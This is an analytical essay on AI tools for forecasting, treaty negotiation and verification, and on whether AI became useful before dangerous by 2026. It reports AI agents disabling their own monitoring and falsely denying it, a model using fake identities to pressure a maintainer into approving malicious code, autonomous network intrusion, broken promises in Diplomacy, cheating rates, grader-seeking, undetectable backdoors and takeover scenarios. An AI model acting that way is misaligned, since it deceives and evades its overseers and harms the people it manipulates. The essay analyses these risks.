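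Work on useful AI may also speed up dangerous AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that some tools, such as negotiation software, have little to do with the main line of AI research. They might attract investment to AI or draw talented people away from it, but either effect is probably very small. A tool that automates research is different, because the same methods could help people build stronger AI, so its benefit has to outweigh the lost preparation time. Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points. A tool that brings dangerous AI forward by three months would then add about 0.75 points of risk, so it is worth building only if it cuts the risk by more than that. Nobody knows the real figures, and people who estimate them differently will disagree about which tools to build.

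### Forecasting

A forecasting AI has to give good probabilities for clearly defined questions. An AI first won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Another AI came second, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The best AI in the spring contest had come third.

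Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the professionals' lead is

lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

where each probability is the one the team gave to what actually happened. The table shows the average lead in each season, as reported by Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column translates it into the professionals' probability on a question where the bots said 50%.

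| Season | Professionals' lead | Professionals' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 56% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 61% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 50.6% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 50.1% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In spring, nine of them had, according to Metaculus.

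Matching the best human forecasters is less impressive than it sounds, because people are not very good at forecasting. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) explains the scores on ForecastBench, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The typical superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record, scores 68.9, and the best AI scores 68.8. The people answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison relies on an adjustment for difficulty.

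The hardest step is from ordinary questions to the ones governments need answered. An official wants to know what a treaty would change, which is a *conditional* question. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. Countries might sign a treaty because AI accidents had become common, and the accidents might continue for a while. A forecaster would then be right to expect more accidents if there is a treaty, even if the treaty prevents some. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

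According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. For example, he says that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

People can check most forecasts against events without having to trust the forecaster. But they can't check a forecast for 2030 until 2030, and if a forecast of extinction were correct, nobody would be left to check it. For the most important questions, people would have to assume that a forecaster's good record on elections and interest rates carries over. They might also lose something by leaving the work to AI. Harford points out that planning exercises make experts and decision-makers think through a problem together, and that forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarized.

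### Negotiation

A treaty that covers 20 issues, with three options for each, has about 3.5 billion possible packages. If one in a million is acceptable to every country, finding one takes about 20 bits of optimization, far more than diplomats can achieve by discussing a few dozen drafts. An AI could compare millions of packages with what each government says it wants and show the negotiators the best ones. The governments can read the text and refuse it, so this search is fairly easy to check.

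The best evidence that AI can draft acceptable compromises comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). More than 5,000 people in Britain, working in small groups, wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model wrote several possible group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule determined the winner. The members then criticized the statement and the AI revised it. When a human participant also acted as mediator, the groups preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Members' views also tended to move closer together.

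This is a real but modest advantage over amateurs, and professional mediators might have done better. Unlike countries negotiating over AI, the participants also had no secrets to protect and didn't have to act on what they agreed.

An AI that negotiates for one side may use its skill against the other. Meta's Cicero scored more than twice the human average in 40 online games of *Diplomacy*, in which players negotiate alliances and can break them. Meta had tried to make it honest, but *AI deception* (Park et al., 2024) describes games in which it made promises it didn't keep. The results are more encouraging when agents have something to gain from a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on more than 100,000 negotiations between AI agents using instructions that people had written. It found that warmer agents generally did better, and that dominant ones were especially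 good at claiming a larger share for themselves.

Getting governments to reveal what they would accept is probably the hardest step. Each has a reason to exaggerate its demands, and a faster mediator doesn't remove that reason. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this incentive can prevent some deals that would benefit both sides. In their standard example, a buyer's value and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each person knows only their own figure. If both can lie or walk away and no outsider subsidizes the sale, even the best procedure loses 44% of the worthwhile deals. The lost deals are the least valuable ones, so they account for only about 16% of the total possible gain.

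The theorem assumes that nobody can check what the two sides say. Forethought hopes that an AI could process private information in complete confidence. If it could read each government's internal assessments and reveal only whether a deal exists, it would solve part of the problem. But each government would have to let a machine read some of its most sensitive documents, and trust that the other had handed over the assessments it actually relies on.

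### Verification

To verify a cap on AI training, inspectors need to know where the chips are and what they are computing. Much of this work requires very little AI. For example, a signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a message within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from its response time.

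Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check the computing itself in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the neural network it is working on.
2. The owner keeps a record of how it trained each network.
3. Inspectors choose some chips at random and ask for the records that explain their fingerprints.
4. They repeat short stretches of the training to see whether the records are true.

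Random checks are effective here. If a company uses 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for forbidden training, inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used for it.

Undeclared chips are harder. AI could help find them by searching satellite images, power records and shipping data. Suppose 10,000 buildings are large enough to hide a data centre and five of them do. An AI that recognizes 90% of hidden data centres and wrongly flags 1% of other buildings would leave about 105 to visit. A visit settles each case, so the AI doesn't have to be especially reliable or trustworthy. The AI would still have about a 41% chance of missing at least one of the five hidden centres.

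Inspectors also have to avoid learning commercial and military secrets. Nuclear researchers faced the same problem, and *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a solution. The warhead's owner loads a set of detectors with the reverse of the pattern that a real warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a real warhead, the two patterns add up to the same total in every detector, which reveals nothing about the design. With a fake, the totals visibly differ. Inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on which object, so the owner can't prepare a special set for the fake.

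No such trick exists for deciding whether a research project is dangerous, because someone has to understand the research. Forethought suggests AI inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak. An inspector might read a company's code inside a sealed computer, report "allowed" or "not allowed", and then lose its memory. Like Arbital's theorem-proving oracle, it would release one bit, so even a hostile inspector could leak very little. But people would have to trust the inspector's report, without the simple program that checked the oracle's proof. The country that built the inspector could have trained it to overlook certain violations. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can find such a hidden flaw in some kinds of model. Each side could send its own inspector,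 but they would then need a way to settle disagreements between the inspectors.

| Task | What works now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Locating declared chips | Estimates from signal delays | A requirement to use them, and protection against tampering |
| Checking what chips compute | Tests of some methods on small models | Secure devices on large clusters, and access for inspectors |
| Finding hidden data centres | Satellite images of large sites | A reliable way to find small or disguised ones |
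| Judging secret research | Human inspectors | An AI that both sides have reason to trust |

Baker and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that countries could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Building and testing the hardware could take years, and AI can shorten only part of that time.

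### Whether better information would bring agreement

All three uses assume that poor information or costly bargaining prevents agreement. The political scientist James Fearon gave this some support in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is expensive, both sides should usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon argued that they may miss it because each hides or exaggerates its strength, or because neither can trust the other to keep a promise. Better information helps with the first problem, and verification helps with part of the second.

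The earlier example of two countries racing to superintelligence shows how much verification might help. Being first was worth 50 to a country, being second 16, and waiting together 63. If both race and are equally likely to win, each gets 33 on average. A country then does better by waiting if it thinks its rival is more than 57% likely to wait too. Even imperfect inspectors could raise its confidence from 40% to 70%, which would be enough to make waiting the better choice.

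But verification wouldn't change the decisions of leaders who think the risk of extinction is small, since they would race whatever their rival did. Good forecasts might change their minds, if the leaders believed them. Neither tool would help with leaders who understand the danger and accept it for a chance at power.

Yudkowsky's objection to using GPT-4 to improve arguments on Twitter also applies here. Better public reasoning doesn't by itself stop a developer who is determined to continue. But the developer needs chips, electricity and legal permission, which better-informed governments could withhold. The tools therefore matter only if someone with the power to stop the developer uses them.

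Modest improvements can add up if an agreement depends on several things going right. Suppose it requires that leaders take the danger seriously, negotiators find terms, inspectors can check them, and legislatures approve. If each has an independent 40% chance, the chance of all four is about 2.6%. Making one of them certain raises this to 6.4%, while raising all four to 60% gives about 13%. That supports Christiano's and Critch's preference for many contributions over one decisive act. But these improvements don't help if some other condition is hopeless, and Yudkowsky thought there was no hope of getting the political will for strict monitoring.

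### Informing people and persuading them

An AI that informs people helps them reach accurate beliefs, whichever way the evidence points, while an AI that persuades them tries to produce a particular belief or decision. The two can look the same in a single conversation, since true facts are often persuasive, but the difference matters when developers start to optimize.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about political issues. Training that optimized a model for persuasion made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

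A forecasting system scored only on what happens doesn't face the same pressure, provided its forecasts can't influence the events much. The mediator in the British experiment is more exposed to it, because it chose statements by predicting what people would endorse. A much stronger version might learn to find wording that people accept without understanding what they have given up. Lawyers and officials can check a treaty for such problems, but AI would be advising them too.

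Coordination tools could also do harm when they work as intended. Forethought warns that tools for making unbreakable commitments could let people extort others with credible threats, and that a small group might use coordination tools to seize and keep power. The group could seize power this way with an AI that is perfectly loyal to it.

If governments won't agree even when they have good information, a limited-AI plan might include using the AI to persuade them to sign the treaty. Arbital's minimality principle counts against this, because the AI could use the same skill to persuade its operators.

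## 2026: Whether useful abilities arrived before dangerous ones

Plans that give AI a substantial job, such as alignment research or treaty inspection, assume that AI will be capable enough to do the job before it is capable enough to disempower humanity. When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, they had to argue from analogies and much weaker systems. By December 2026, AI had solved famous problems in mathematics and was doing a growing share of AI research. It had also broken into a hardened simulated network and, in several documented cases, gone beyond what people had asked it to do.

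### Two famous problems

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Alpöge published no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). In September an internal OpenAI model had solved another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

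Few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

It took Alpöge and Claude months to find the proof, but other people needed only about a day to check it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the checker and its main library of mathematics, describe confirming four things:

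- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

Two of those checkers have mathematical proofs that they can't accept a false argument. Nobody has to trust Claude, or even understand what it did, to know the theorem is true.

This is much like Arbital's theorem-proving oracle. Arbital didn't count a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as pivotal, and predicted that even with such an oracle the world "would still be in danger". That prediction was right, since companies are still racing to build stronger AI and neither proof gives them a way to align it.

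So a task can require an enormous amount of optimization without requiring an AI that could take over. This counts against a crude version of the pessimistic answer, that all very hard tasks are dangerous. It doesn't count against the weak form, which is only about tasks that would end the danger.

The proof came from Claude, a general model that also writes software and works as an agent. In 2021 Yudkowsky had imagined a narrower system that had learned a vast number of mathematical patterns and little else. Developers might still be able to build a system that is strong at mathematics and knows nothing about people, but they had little commercial reason to, and the general model produced the proof first.

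Claude also had human guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work, starting with a simpler version of the setting, and says that one of Claude's later ideas was essential to the proof. The hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October involved much less human guidance, since most came from a single prompt.

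Yudkowsky called the Riemann proof "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". This fits his 2021 comment that an AI might prove the hypothesis before any AI could end the world, since a warning is useful only if it comes before the danger. Williams also considers the opposite possibility, that the skill doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case models might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

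### Research inside the companies

AI research is a better test than mathematics, because several plans need AI that can do AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This is its term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

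New figures followed in November, all of them OpenAI's own estimates of how often its agents finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones.

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

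These agents are very useful to someone who checks their work and much less useful to someone who doesn't. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks of four to eight hours each. An agent that succeeds at each with a probability of 35% gets all ten right about one time in 36,000. If a person can recognize each failure and have the agent try again, the project takes about 29 attempts. (This assumes that a new attempt has the same chance as the first, which is too optimistic if the agent lacks some skill the task needs.)

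To study the effect on a whole company, staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't be surprising. It guesses that AI is responsible for roughly 80% of the present acceleration.

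Outsiders can't check much of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The public evidence is weaker. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

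If the figure of two is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them, and that part hasn't sped up. Better methods must therefore be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

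speed of research = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra's final guess, which she calls very uncertain, is that AI now multiplies the researchers' labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

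As a rough estimate from the same formula, alignment research would go about 3.2 times as fast if AI also multiplied its researchers' labour by ten and they got no extra computing power. The actual gain is probably smaller, because alignment research contains more fuzzy tasks than the work METR measured. Agents in the 2026 trials of automated alignment research also did much better on tasks that had a reliable score.

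### Breaking into networks

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the strongest evidence so far of a dangerous ability, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitated a company with hardened systems, and its designers planted no weaknesses for an attacker to find. Both OpenAI models took over the network without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both also did original security research in the process.

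The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more access at the start than intended. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out. But OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network, so AI models took about eight months to go from beating that network to beating the hardest one.

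A misaligned AI could use this ability to run copies of itself on other people's computers, steal money or hide from its developer. That would be a good start toward disempowering humanity, but taking over a company's network is still far from enough, because the AI would also have to overcome governments and everyone else who resists it.

### Whether the agents follow instructions

A very capable AI is much less dangerous if it reliably does what people want. Two cases from 2026 show how agents can fail to do so. On 20 October, OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. In the other case, summarized by Bot Mutiny,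 Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real person who maintained a GitHub project into approving malicious code. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

In the first case, the agents weakened a countermeasure, and in the second, Claude tried to manipulate someone who had the authority to say no. A takeover would require similar behaviour, though neither case looks like an attempt at one.

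To find out how common misbehaviour is, the security company Gray Swan tested agents in 25 scenarios that gave them a chance to cheat. It published the results in early December in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best result is encouraging because it shows that a model can be very capable and still rarely cheat. But an agent that works all day could face 100 similar opportunities to cheat, and at a rate of 0.8% it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it does in ordinary use. Because many companies release agents, the worst models on the list matter as well as the best.

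Cheating rates don't show what goal a model is pursuing. Højmark and colleagues studied models' goals in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions chose the behavior the grader would reward more often than earlier versions did.

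In that run, more training increased both the model's skill and a worrying aim. A model that mainly seeks its grader's approval will do good work only while the grader can tell good work from bad, and it has some incentive to interfere with the grading. However, this is only one training run, and companies normally add safety training that could reduce the effect.

### What a takeover needs besides intelligence

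Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that intelligence alone gives an AI little power. The AI also needs knowledge, some of which only experiments can provide, and *control*, meaning the actions that its tools, permissions and physical access allow. If so, an AI could be far more intelligent than people and still be below the danger threshold.

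In Luuk's model, an AI makes discoveries by choosing ideas to test. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas are any good, then

chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β)*r*

Suppose only one idea in 1,000 is good. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in about 10% of tests, and a superintelligence with a β of 0.9 succeeds in about 90%, so the superintelligence is nearly nine times as fast. If a new weapon takes 50 successful tests, run one at a time, and each test takes a month, the researcher needs 41 years and the superintelligence four years and eight months. If each test takes an hour on a computer, the superintelligence needs just over two days.

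Luuk's simulations gave similar results. Slow physical tests held back even the most intelligent agent. Requiring authorization for some steps in a digital task reduced the superintelligent agent's speed from 8.6 times that of an ordinary agent to 2.8 times. Luuk therefore recommends restricting what AI systems may do and what they can find out, and deliberately keeping physical steps in dangerous processes.

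This is a good reason to think the danger threshold is higher for a takeover that depends on new physical technology. But the limit on speed follows partly from Luuk's modeling assumption that each test takes the same time whoever runs it. A clever AI might run many tests at once, or replace most of them with calculation, as AlphaFold did for much of the laboratory work on protein shapes. It might also persuade people to run experiments for it.

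Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital fields, where tests are fast. These include cyberattacks and much of AI research. An AI that takes over by digital means may need only a little physical help. Companies are also giving agents the control that Luuk wants to restrict, because an agent that has to ask permission for everything saves them less work.

### Whether there is a sweet spot

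The evidence supports the view that, for some kinds of work, AI became useful before it became dangerous. AI has proved major theorems and carried out useful alignment experiments when it probably couldn't have disempowered humanity. METR reaches a similar conclusion about an earlier generation in *Review of the “Risks from automated R&D” section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It judges that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, although those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

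The fact that no AI has taken over is weaker evidence than it seems that none could. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that today's best models could take over, and that a model able to do so would have had only a 20% chance of trying by now, because it might not want to or might be waiting for a better opportunity. Seeing no attempt should lower their estimate only to about 44%. Tests of particular abilities are therefore more informative than the absence of a takeover.

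In other areas, the useful and dangerous abilities are nearly the same. A model that finds software flaws for a company can also find them for an attacker, and whether it helps or harms depends on who uses it and how fast the software's owners install repairs. AI that improves the training of honest models can also help build stronger ones. Computer security and AI research therefore fit Yudkowsky's claim that similar tasks draw on the same abilities, while mathematics fits Ngo's expectations better.

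Even in these areas, the two thresholds may differ, because an attacker may need more of the same ability to defeat the world's defences than an assistant needs to do something useful. But if every improvement in a plan's AI also brings the danger closer, the plan depends on how much time passes between reaching the two thresholds.

### How long the window lasts

Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, AI would take 12 months to get from a plan's usefulness threshold to the danger threshold. If the pace doubles, this window lasts six months. The table shows the same calculation for other speeds in METR's range, and for an original window of three years.

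| Pace of progress | Window of 12 months at the old pace | Window of 36 months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 36 months |
| 1.4 times as fast | 8.6 months | 26 months |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 18 months |
| Three times as fast | 4 months | 12 months |

Nobody knows how long the window is, and its length differs from plan to plan. It would shrink further if AI kept accelerating its own development. If progress is twice as fast when the window opens and its speed doubles again every six months, a window that would have lasted 12 months at the original pace lasts about four and a half.

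A shorter window hurts some plans more than others. If the window shrinks from 12 months to six but AI makes alignment research 3.2 times as fast, researchers do about 19 months' worth of work, more than they would have done in 12 months without AI. A treaty that takes a year to negotiate doesn't get finished. Volunteers who repair software were already falling behind, and they don't work twice as fast because AI development has sped up. Fast progress therefore favours plans in which AI does most of the work, and those plans also require people to trust AI the most.

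Opinions differ on whether the acceleration will continue. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that people are running out of time, though he adds that companies could still choose to stop or governments could stop them. He was surprised that METR's report surprised so many people. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

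In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now expects a much earlier date for AI doing all AI research, but has become only moderately more confident that progress will then keep getting faster without more computing power. AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress so far without running out of computing power for experiments, but it could still run out later. Such a shortage might lengthen the end of the window, when AI is most useful and most dangerous.

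Paul Christiano is among the most worried. In 2022 he expected AI to be able to do valuable alignment research before it could take over. In November 2026 he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His 2022 and 2026 views are compatible, because AI can be useful first and still become dangerous before people have made enough use of it.

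Others expect much longer timelines. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel answered before the summer's acceleration and the proofs that followed.

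These forecasts are about a different event from Christiano's. An AI might take over without being able to do every job, so the danger could come well before full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Even on his relatively slow forecast, such an AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving before a ten-year plan is a quarter complete.
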